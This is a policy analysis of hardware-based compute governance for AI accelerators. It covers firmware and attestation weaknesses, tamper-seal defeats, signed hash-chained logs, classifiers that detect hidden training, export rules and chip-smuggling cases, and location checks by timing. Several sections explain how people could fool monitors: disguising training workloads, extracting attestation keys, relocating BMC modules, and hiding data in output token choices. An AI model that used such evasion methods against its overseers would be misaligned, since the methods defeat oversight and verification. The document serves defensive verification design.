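BMC firmware has a poor record. NVIDIA's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package commonly used in modern servers, and wrote nine working exploits, without access to the source code. Manufacturers are sometimes slow to fix such flaws. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes weaknesses in how Supermicro's BMCs checked that new firmware was genuine. Researchers at the security company Binarly got around the first two fixes. A third round of fixes worked in January 2026, a year after the original disclosure. Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, but other checks blocked reinstallation of the older versions that Binarly tested.

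Security bulletins usually describe an outside attacker who must gain administrator access before installing false firmware. The owner already has that access. The owner also decides when to install fixes, and one who wants to cheat may prefer a version with a known vulnerability. A verifier could require the version number, but a compromised BMC may report a false one. Moore cites an implant discovered in 2021 on Hewlett Packard Enterprise controllers that faked a firmware upgrade and remained in place.

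Attestation is supposed to solve this problem by having trusted hardware sign the report. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that physical access can defeat it. They attacked trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that should keep their contents secret even from the machine's operator. By observing traffic between the processor and its memory, they extracted signing keys from Intel machines with fully trusted status. Their setup cost less than $1,000, compared with around $170,000 estimated in earlier work, and used secondhand equipment that a hobbyist could buy.

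With those keys they could sign false reports about Intel's protected environments. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing the check. If a monitoring scheme relied on these reports, the owner could run forbidden work on one machine while the verifier received valid-looking evidence about another.

The manufacturers do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise said the company planned no mitigations. That position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the operator to guard the building, but it is little use to a regulator who suspects the operator of tampering.

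Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain viable for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. They describe two workarounds that some services have adopted. Users can check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept reports only from particular processors in places they trust. Both make supervised access necessary again, and neither helps if the suspect owns the secure facility.

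### Whether AI has made these attacks cheaper

AI has probably made firmware flaws easier to find. Moore used language models to help unpack and analyze 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. The models processed 38 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in one month. The project produced 123 confirmed findings, 35 draft advisories covering eight vendors, and 396 failed experiments. NVIDIA's team had found its 18 flaws by 2023 in a single firmware package.

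The two projects had different aims and neither provides a cost per flaw, so the comparison is only suggestive. The clearest change is that a small team can now examine most of a market instead of one product. The skill also does not seem confined to one company's AI. Moore gave a single firmware module to eight models, including ones from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and all eight identified at least two of the twelve issues Moore was tracking.

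However, the project was still run by an expert, Moore, who had published attack tools for BMCs in 2013. Most leads failed when checked, and a novice using the same models might have been overwhelmed by the false ones. Some of the work also needed physical machines, and Moore's team tested its findings on nine servers. There is less reason to think that AI has helped attackers much with soldering or opening enclosures. Chuang and colleagues attribute their low costs to cheap secondhand parts and simple tools.

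Defenders can use the same methods, and Moore's draft advisories should lead to fixes. But a fix helps the verifier only if the owner installs it. When the owner is the adversary, making vulnerabilities easier to find probably favors the attacker unless the device blocks old firmware.

Removal is cheap for every adversary while controls are unbound. Once they are bound, the cost depends more on the number of servers and on how well a method that works on one server works on the others. A smuggler can hire a workshop and pass the bill on to the buyer. A cheating owner could also afford the work but would have to keep the workshop quiet. Petrie and Aarne think that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to defeating the control and, if they found a flaw in its logic, exploit that flaw across all its accelerators.

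### What seal tests found

The argument's remaining premise is that the removal will go unnoticed or unpunished. Tamper-evident seals are the cheapest way to reveal it, but decades of testing have shown that they are easier to defeat than they look.

Much of the evidence comes from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory reported that, in an early study, the team defeated every seal it examined. The attacks took between three seconds and two hours, and four minutes on average. Most involved opening the seal, closing it again and repairing any damage. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) then assessed another 198 seals. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs, about 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards.

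More expensive seals were only slightly harder to defeat. In the early study, each extra dollar added less than a second to the time needed to defeat a seal. In a later analysis of 393 attacks, it added about a quarter of a second, and price correlated only weakly with difficulty.

At four minutes each, one person could open and repair the seals on 1,000 servers in about 67 hours, and ten people could do it in a working day. This estimate is crude because the four-minute figure comes from tests of seals for many uses, including cargo, but not of seals on AI servers. Even so, a data-center owner would have as much time and privacy as the testers had.

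One response is to build seals that hold secret information showing that nobody has opened them, and that destroy this information when someone does. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* presents four such devices, and the PUF enclosure in the FlexHEG proposals uses the same idea. An attacker would have to recreate the secret, which should be much harder than erasing or repairing a conventional seal's record that someone opened it. These seals still need independent testing, since many conventional ones presumably looked convincing to their designers.

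Johnston's team also stressed how people use seals. DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it* reprints the team's list of common myths, including that seals have no value because all of them can be defeated, and that seals with electronic readers do not need manual inspection. An inspector who knows what a particular seal looks like after an attack has a much better chance of spotting tampering than one who only checks that the number matches.

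An inspector who misses most repaired seals may still catch large-scale tampering. Suppose an owner opens 1,000 of 10,000 sealed servers, and an inspector examines 100 at random and recognizes a repaired seal only one time in five. The chance of catching at least one is about 87%. If the owner opens just ten servers, the chance falls to about 2%. Examining more servers would not help if the attack left no trace that the inspector could recognize.

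The number of servers an owner would have to compromise depends on the violation. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), breaking rules on AI development would require compromising a large number of chips, but a few could be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment. Seals and sampling are therefore more promising against a secret frontier training run than against someone who wants to strip the safety training from an existing model.

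The same report focuses mostly on detection and assumes that retaliation can deter any attack that someone detects. That is plausible for a cloud operator, who could lose customers and contracts, and for a data-center owner with assets that a court can reach. It is much less plausible for a smuggler, whose servers inspectors may never see again. A state that has seized a data center does not need to repair the seals, because everyone already knows who has the servers.

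## Cloud operators who want to prove compliance

Removable controls suit compliant cloud operators better than they suit any of the other three parties. A compliant operator gains when customers, auditors and regulators believe its claims, so it has a good reason to keep the control installed. But the evidence has to be convincing, and an honest operator would gain nothing from a monthly report that a dishonest one could produce just as easily.

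Even if the operator is honest, a customer might rent accelerators for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and secretly use them to train a new model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) assumes that such a customer controls its own software but not the host's operating system or hardware. The customer can still disguise the work, give a false identity or split a training run among several clouds.

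A dishonest employee may have both a key to the server room and the password to the log server. They could run a private job on idle accelerators overnight and then delete the logs. Management wants to catch this as much as the verifier does, so it has good reason to send the logs somewhere the employee cannot reach.

An operator whose management later changes its mind is harder to handle. It may be honest in January, then get a very good offer from a forbidden customer in June. A well-designed record can prevent management from altering the January entries, but it can't force them to keep recording. It can only make it obvious that they stopped, so the contract has to penalize stopping. If the operator keeps the log running but starts to falsify it, the verifier is dealing with a cheating data-center owner.

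### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Suppose a device in each server writes an entry every hour with its measurements, the time and a sequence number. The device then computes a hash of the entry, and includes the previous hash in the calculation:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function. Changing entry 100 changes hash 100, which changes hash 101, and so on up to the newest hash. An employee who wants to alter one hour's entry therefore has to recompute every hash from that entry onward.

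Rebuilding is easy, though, because a 30-day month has only 720 hourly entries, and an ordinary computer could recalculate their hashes in less than a second. So the device also signs each hash with a key that never leaves it, and immediately sends the newest hash to the verifier. The signature stops an employee with the log server's password from making valid replacements. The verifier's copy protects even against someone who has stolen the key, because a rewritten January log would no longer produce the hash that the verifier received on January 31. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so sending it uses almost no bandwidth.

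A device could still produce a month of plausible log entries in one afternoon and release them on schedule. To prevent this, the verifier sends the device random numbers, as in attestation, but at unpredictable times, and the device includes each one in its next entry. If the verifier sends a number on Tuesday and receives the hash of the entry containing it on Wednesday, the entry must have been written between those two times.

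These protections apply to the record only after the device has made its measurements, so if a power probe is attached to the wrong cable, the device will produce a correctly signed and chained record of the wrong server.

### A claim that a cluster ran only inference

A cloud operator might claim that a cluster of 1,000 servers, with 8,000 accelerators, ran only inference for 30 days. A verifier could check the claim as follows.

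| Step | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud lists the 1,000 servers | Which hardware the claim covers | The cluster has no other servers |
| Devices measure power or traffic | How active each server was, and in what pattern | The sensors are on the right wires and receive true signals |
| Devices chain the entries, and the verifier keeps the newest hash | Nobody has changed or removed entries since then | The hash function is sound |
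| Devices sign the hashes | The entries came from those devices | Nobody else has the keys or can forge signatures |
| The verifier sends random numbers | The devices were working during the month | Nobody could predict the numbers |
| Software classifies the measurements | The activity looked like inference | Disguised training would look different |
| The verifier re-runs a random sample of jobs | The declared jobs produced the declared outputs | The cloud kept the data, and the jobs are repeatable |
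| The verifier adds up the time the jobs needed | How much computing time remains unexplained | The re-runs give a fair estimate of the original time |

Undeclared servers and falsified sensors would defeat the first two steps, but they are mainly a problem with owners who cheat. A compliant cloud is more likely to have an out-of-date inventory or a badly fitted probe.

The last step is useful because it does not depend on recognizing training. The cluster has 5.76 million accelerator-hours in the month. If re-runs suggest that the declared inference needed 60% of them, about 2.3 million are unexplained. Training Llama 3 for 54 days on 16,000 H100s took 20.7 million accelerator-hours, about nine times as many. The record would therefore rule out a training run of that size on this cluster, but the unexplained hours would be more than enough to fine-tune an existing model. Power readings could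 account for some of those hours by showing that many of the accelerators were idle.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this approach compute accounting. The paper cites Yonadav Shavit for the idea of re-running part of the declared work. In 2023, Shavit proposed monitoring computation to verify compliance with rules on large training runs.

A regulator trying to slow AI development would also learn little from a true claim that the cluster ran only inference. Developers train many models on text generated by other models, so the cluster could spend the whole month producing training data for a model elsewhere. Ansari expects the boundary between training and inference to become less reliable as models do more of their computation at inference time and as fine-tuning improves. A cloud operator would probably do better to promise something narrower,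 such as which models it ran and how many accelerator-hours each one used.

### How well measurements identify training

Accelerators already report power draw, temperature, memory use and several other readings. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. The runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, and collecting the readings did not measurably slow the work. WAVE, another system they discuss, reads more detailed performance counters and adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, which no cloud operator would accept.

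The classifier also wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. A month contains 86,400 half-minute windows, so if that rate applied to each window separately, an honest cloud would get about 2,600 false alarms per accelerator each month. A sensible verifier would ignore isolated alarms and look for ones that persist for hours, but the cloud and the verifier may not agree on how many to ignore. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator would want the classifier to catch every training run, while a cloud would rather avoid accusing legitimate customers.

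The researchers also tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, they developed 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on previously unseen disguises but fell to about 43% on the hardest one.

These readings are good evidence for a cloud operator monitoring its customers, because the operator collects them itself, but much weaker evidence for anyone monitoring the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) note in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software under the operator's control reads the counters, so the operator could invent the values or replay old ones from an authorized job.

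Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognize when the model's weights changed, which does not happen in inference. They then tested four ways of disguising training, each on a detector trained only on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises. The fourth made small, infrequent weight changes between long stretches of real inference, and the detector caught 48 to 88% of that training. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a weight change raised this to at least 98%.

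The disguises reduce training speed by 28.1% to 69.3%. For a customer who pays by the hour, the same training run would cost 39% to 226% more, so even a disguise that works might not be worth using.

This result is promising but comes from a single accelerator running models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. An 8,000-accelerator cluster would need 8,000 probes, or some way of moving a smaller number around unpredictably. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect the regulator to need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. A cloud operator that wants to prove compliance might agree to that, but the other three parties probably would not.

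A meter on the building's electricity supply would be far less intrusive. In synchronous training, all the accelerators calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in step. Using a model of a data center and a meter, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm, and that hiding it would be expensive. In a real cloud, the meter would measure the combined load of many customers, and a customer who was legitimately training would trigger a detection. The meter seems best suited to a building where no training is allowed.

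*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes another source of evidence, network taps on each server that would log random samples of the data going in and out. The taps might also confirm that most of a cluster's memory held particular data at a given moment, such as the weights of an approved model. This would help support a claim that the cluster is used only for inference, since training needs a lot of memory for other things. Tapping the links of individual chips would reveal more but be very difficult, and taps further from the chips reveal less.

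### Re-running a sample of the work

Cankaya and colleagues give the most detailed design for re-running. Their taps hash everything that enters or leaves a cluster, and the cloud operator has to keep the original data and track which requests each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 network frames, with one token of output per frame, and two requests produce 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator sends both requests and their answers to a secure facility, which runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 frames and checks that they give the same hash.

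Sampling makes this practical. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing a cloud that misreported 0.1% of its records, regardless of the total number of records. The amount of data each hash covers also matters. One hash per frame creates an enormous number of hashes to store, while one hash per month would force the facility to repeat the whole month's work to check it.

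Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have 1,260 petabytes of original data to store each year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

Getting exactly the same output twice is harder, because accelerators round their results and the rounding can depend on the order of the additions. The same request may produce a slightly different answer when the accelerator processes it alongside other requests. Inference is already repeatable on many systems when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results regardless of the batch, apparently with little loss of speed. The cloud operator would still have to log the software versions, the random seeds and which requests it processed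 together.

If a facility tolerates small differences, a dishonest employee can hide data in them. The employee could choose between nearly equivalent words to spell out a message, at about 0.1 bits per token. One conversation would leak very little, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully busy cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A real leak would probably be much slower, because the employee would need to control every output in the cluster to reach that rate.

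Nobody has yet tested the whole design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the traffic-cleaning step in software, and it ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. They cite other groups' devices that do similar jobs at full speed. Financial exchanges are an encouraging precedent. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, uses dozens of taps to timestamp trades in a market where regulators demand complete records and some traders try to hide their activity.

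### Foreign customers and the remote-access rule

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examined how clouds could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A cloud could verify its customers' identities, classify their workloads and account for the computing power they use. Rahman and Tajdari quote the paper's description of clouds as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers." The idea has become more pressing because a company that cannot legally buy an accelerator may be able to rent one in another country. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China, so the same company could be both a cloud operator and a smuggler.

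The US government restricted such rentals in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to a data center that they know will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Those that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

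"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-accelerator servers. The total covers a single data center or several that work together as one.

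A signed log could help a cloud operator stay below the threshold. It would record how many accelerators each customer account used each hour, and the operator could add up the accelerators used by accounts that belong to restricted companies. The log would be more useful than a one-off certificate because the rule also applies to a data center that takes on these customers after buying the chips.

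But no device in a server can determine who owns a company. The cloud operator has to establish that from documents, and if a customer deceives the operator, the log will contain accurate measurements under the wrong name. The classifiers also help little with the exemption, because they distinguish training from inference but not recommender systems from language models.

Customers could also get around the rule by splitting their work across clouds. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, a company that rented 500 H100s from each of four unconnected clouds would apparently not push any of them over the threshold. The clouds would have to compare records to notice, and competitors rarely share customer lists. It would be more realistic for them all to report to one body. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) says the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced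 in June 2026, would let clouds voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

### Whether auditors will want these records

Demand may also come from auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in early December 2026. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

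An auditor cannot tell from a company's models alone whether it has disclosed all its large training runs. Data center records would help, and a company that rents its computing power would have to get them from its cloud provider. A provider that could supply signed records might then have an advantage over one that could only supply a letter.

This is still a guess about where auditing will go. The auditors' stated job is to monitor the safety of models, and they could do that for years without inspecting servers. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as nonbinding. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own a large share of the world's AI computing power, were not among the six companies. For now, the remote-access rule is probably the stronger source of demand, because a cloud operator that breaks it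 could lose access to new chips.

### How long signed records stay trustworthy

An auditor may need to check a record years after a device signed it, and a disclosure on December 5, 2026 made it harder to promise that such a check will be reliable. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

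The statement does not identify the affected methods, so cloud operators cannot yet tell whether their monitoring devices use one of them. If they do, an attacker might eventually work out a device's secret key from its public key. The attacker could then sign a false entry dated 2026 with a signature that looks valid.

A verifier who had kept the hashes could still reject the forgery. The attacker would need a false entry with the same hash as the real one, which is a different problem from forging a signature. This is a strong reason to send hashes off site every day instead of storing a signed log on site and producing it on request.

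A court or a new auditor would have to trust that the verifier's copies were genuine. An independent timestamping service could address this by signing the newest hash with a post-quantum method. Each hash depends on the ones before it, so one new signature would cover the whole log. The service has to sign before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a new signature shows only that the log existed on the day of signing. A cloud operator that expects to need its 2026 records in 2030 should probably have them re-signed on about the same timetable as Anthropic and OpenAI.

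Off-die devices have an advantage over controls inside the chip because the operator can replace them separately. If a monitoring card has an outdated signing method built into its root of trust, the operator can buy a new card, whereas the same flaw in an accelerator may remain until the operator replaces the accelerator itself.

The original data may not last as long as the signatures. If the cloud operator deletes its customers' requests after a year, the verifier can still use the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the log, but will have nothing left to re-run.

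### Confidentiality

Cloud operators sell privacy as well as computing power, and many would object to letting an outsider attach sensors to their servers. The objection has some force, because an auditor's power probe could also be a very effective spying tool. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from processors to recover the structure and weights of AI models. In related work, researchers reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide up their computation.

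Cloud operators could record less, which should reduce what the measurements leak. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked nearly as well when they kept only one in every 256 samples, or about 39,000 a second instead of 10 million. Rahman and Tajdari's readings, taken once a second, contain no prompts, weights or training data. An operator would still want someone to attack the actual sensor before promising customers that it was safe.

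A verifier could work out what a message says from its hash, even though hash functions can't be reversed, by hashing likely messages and looking for a match. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could make a table of all 200,000 hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or covering about 100 frames with each hash, to make guessing impractical. The optical splitters in their design also let the cloud operator check that only hashes are leaving.

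Re-running is the hardest part to reconcile with privacy, because somebody has to handle the real requests and the real model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a data center that all sides trust not to leak, but calls this "a tall order." This arrangement might be easier for a cloud operator and an auditor in the same country, who can sign a contract and sue each other, than for two rival governments.

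Many cloud operators also could not hand over the data even if they wanted to, because a company that rents out whole servers often has no access to its customers' prompts or weights. Each customer would have to agree to re-runs and keep the necessary records. The operator could measure power and traffic for everyone and offer re-runs only on certain clusters, perhaps at a discount, but customers with something to hide would presumably pay full price to avoid them.

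## Chip smugglers and resellers

A cloud operator that wants to prove compliance will keep a control plugged in, but server smugglers have no reason to. They hold the hardware for days or weeks, mostly boxed and without power, which is about the worst situation for an off-die control. Such a control might still help at a few points along the smuggling route, and US prosecutors have described enough schemes to show where.

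Few people now deny that diversion happens. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believes people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips.

### Resellers, brokers and buyers

Chip designers often do not sell directly to the companies that use their chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. The chip could be diverted at any of these sales.

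A careless reseller fills an order without asking why an unknown company needs 50 AI servers. It earns an ordinary sales margin and probably doesn't know how to alter a server's firmware. But it has a registered business, a bank account and suppliers who could cut it off, so it is quite exposed to the law.

Organized brokers supply the paperwork that careless resellers fail to question. Brokers mostly need to understand freight, customs forms and company registration, although they can hire technicians. Their markup on forbidden hardware can be much larger than a reseller's margin. Their legal exposure depends on where they live and keep their money.

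The final buyer wants to use the accelerators, which could be worth far more to them than any reseller's markup. A buyer in China can also employ engineers or pay one of the repair workshops that already service restricted chips. Such a buyer has little to fear from a US court.

### From authorized sale to installation

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same route in four US prosecutions. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia reroutes the shipment to China. One alleged front in Tampa, Florida, was called Janford Realtor. In each case, the US supplier's sale was legal, and the diversion happened further down the supply chain.

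| Stage | What happens to the server | What an off-die control could do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized sale | The seller ships it to a front company | Nothing yet, but the seller can install the control and record which accelerators are with it |
| Delivery | It arrives at the declared address and may never be switched on | Report in, if the buyer must connect it by a deadline |
| Repackaging | The broker removes boxes and labels | Nothing, because it has no power, and the broker can throw it away |
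| Transshipment | Freight companies carry it through another country | Nothing, unless it has its own battery |
| Inspection | The broker shows real or fake servers | Answer a challenge, if the inspector insists on switching it on |
| Installation | The buyer connects the accelerators | Report the new location or, if bound to the accelerators, stop them working |

A server's BMC can't report while the server is unplugged, including on the way from the front company's warehouse to the buyer's data center. A verifier could treat missing reports as a warning sign by requiring every server to report within, say, 30 days of delivery and every day after that. The broker would then need a real building with power and a network connection, at least for a while. However, legitimate resellers also keep servers in boxes for months, so the verifier would have to investigate some of them too.

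No smuggler will install a retrofit voluntarily, so either the seller must install it before shipping or a previous owner must install it before the server goes on the secondhand market.

### What courts have established and what prosecutors allege

Operation Gatekeeper is the best-documented case because it has produced guilty pleas. According to the Department of Justice, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators.

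That figure is larger than the value of the chips that reached China, which prosecutors estimate at about $50 million. Hsu and the company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina and paid $53 million, the local news site Covering Katy reported from court documents. The shipments went through Singapore and Malaysia with false documents. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China, according to the Dallas Express, and the authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, with sentencing scheduled for February 2026.

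Two other men in the same operation had been charged but not convicted. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, was charged with conspiring to violate export law, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, was charged with conspiring to smuggle goods.

The Supermicro case is much larger, but its central claims are still allegations. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies the defendants as a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, a contractor, and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior executive. The Department of Justice alleges that they diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. A front company that the indictment calls Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers over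 2024 and 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. A logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on.

Prosecutors say the defendants fooled Supermicro's compliance team by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. The defendants allegedly used hair dryers to peel the shipping labels off genuine packages, then put the labels on the fakes, Fortune (2026) reported. Liaw resigned the day after his arrest in March 2026 and had pleaded not guilty by early May.

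In October 2026, federal authorities arrested the chief executive of a California technology company over another $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors again describe false paperwork and a route through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, is at a much earlier stage. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* traces the Commerce Department's inquiry back to 2024. The case later moved to the Justice Department, but much of this account comes from unnamed officials. As of December 1, 2026, there were no public charges or court filings, so no court record shows how many chips may have been diverted. Huang has told House investigators that some NVIDIA chips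 ended up in China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) describes his defense as a claim that NVIDIA did not know, and reports that a Republican senator wants to see the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned the company.

### How many chips smugglers move

Faisal's total for the four prosecutions is $974 million. The Gatekeeper, Supermicro and California cases account for about $970 million of that, if the Supermicro figure is $510 million. But the total includes all $160 million of the Gatekeeper chips, and only $50 million worth arrived. Counting only those that arrived lowers the total to about $864 million.

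Nobody knows how much chip smuggling the authorities have missed. Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI have used such cases to build statistical models of the total. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that stays hidden, and the estimated total changes a lot depending on whether that share is 50% or 90%. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of the 20 million that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025, but it would fill over 56,000 eight-chip servers.

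Comparing the estimate with the court cases requires a rough price per chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report about more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about $37,500 per chip. At this price, $864 million buys 23,000 chips, or 5% of the estimate. If every server in the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro arrangement went to China, that figure would rise to about 76,000 chips, or 17%.

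Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese companies obtained over $1 billion worth of smuggled NVIDIA GPUs in three months of 2025. At the same pace and price, that would be about 210,000 chips over two years. This is less than half the larger estimate of 450,000, but close enough that the estimate doesn't look absurd.

### Locating a chip by its response time

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no message can travel faster. A verifier can therefore limit how far away a device is by timing its reply. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the device a random number. The device signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. If the whole exchange takes time T, the device's distance d from the landmark satisfies:

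d ≤ cT / 2

Here c is the speed of light, and we divide by two because the signal travels both ways. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the device is at most 300 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or at least 26 through ordinary optical fiber, in which light travels about 200 km per millisecond.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so he can make the chip appear farther away than it is, which is rarely useful, but not closer. A slow network can also make an honest owner's chip appear too far away. If a chip in Malaysia took 20 milliseconds to answer a ping from Singapore, the verifier could only conclude that it was within 3,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes much of southern China. The verifier can address this by pinging the chip many times and using the fastest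 reply.

If a device also needs 4 milliseconds to compute a signature, the distance limit grows by 600 km. The verifier could subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it was sure that nobody could make the device sign faster.

Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one warehouse from another in the same city. GPS is more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only timing checks look feasible and fairly cheap.

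Smugglers could not defeat signed timing checks by routing the pings through a proxy in an approved country. A proxy in Singapore without the signing key would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which would add a delay. Tech Policy Press objects that smugglers could use such a proxy, and this is true of systems that look only at an internet address.

But a proxy that had the key could answer immediately. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract keys from a chip. They propose identifying each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and in small tests their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. That is encouraging, but a real system would have to distinguish millions of GPUs, including some whose owners were trying to confuse it.

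### Which part of the server has answered

The calculation limits only the distance to the component that holds the key. If that component is the BMC, a broker could pull out its plug-in module, fit it to a cheap motherboard in Singapore, and send the accelerators to China with a replacement module. Every reply would arrive within 2 milliseconds with a valid signature, but the verifier would have located only the BMC, not the accelerators. A key in a DPU has the same weakness.

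The deception would be more convincing if the broker put each original BMC inside a dummy replica of its server. An inspector would then see the right number of machines, and each would pass the location check.

The BMC could pass the random number to each accelerator and return the accelerators' own signatures, so the accelerators would have to be close enough to answer in time. This would be better than having the BMC send a list of their serial numbers, since a tampered BMC could keep sending the old list. But signing depends on a key and suitable firmware inside the accelerator, so the check is no longer entirely off-die.

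Older accelerators may not support attestation. NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, uses attestation only on Blackwell and later generations, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide. It runs without attestation on the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200 chips that Hsu smuggled.

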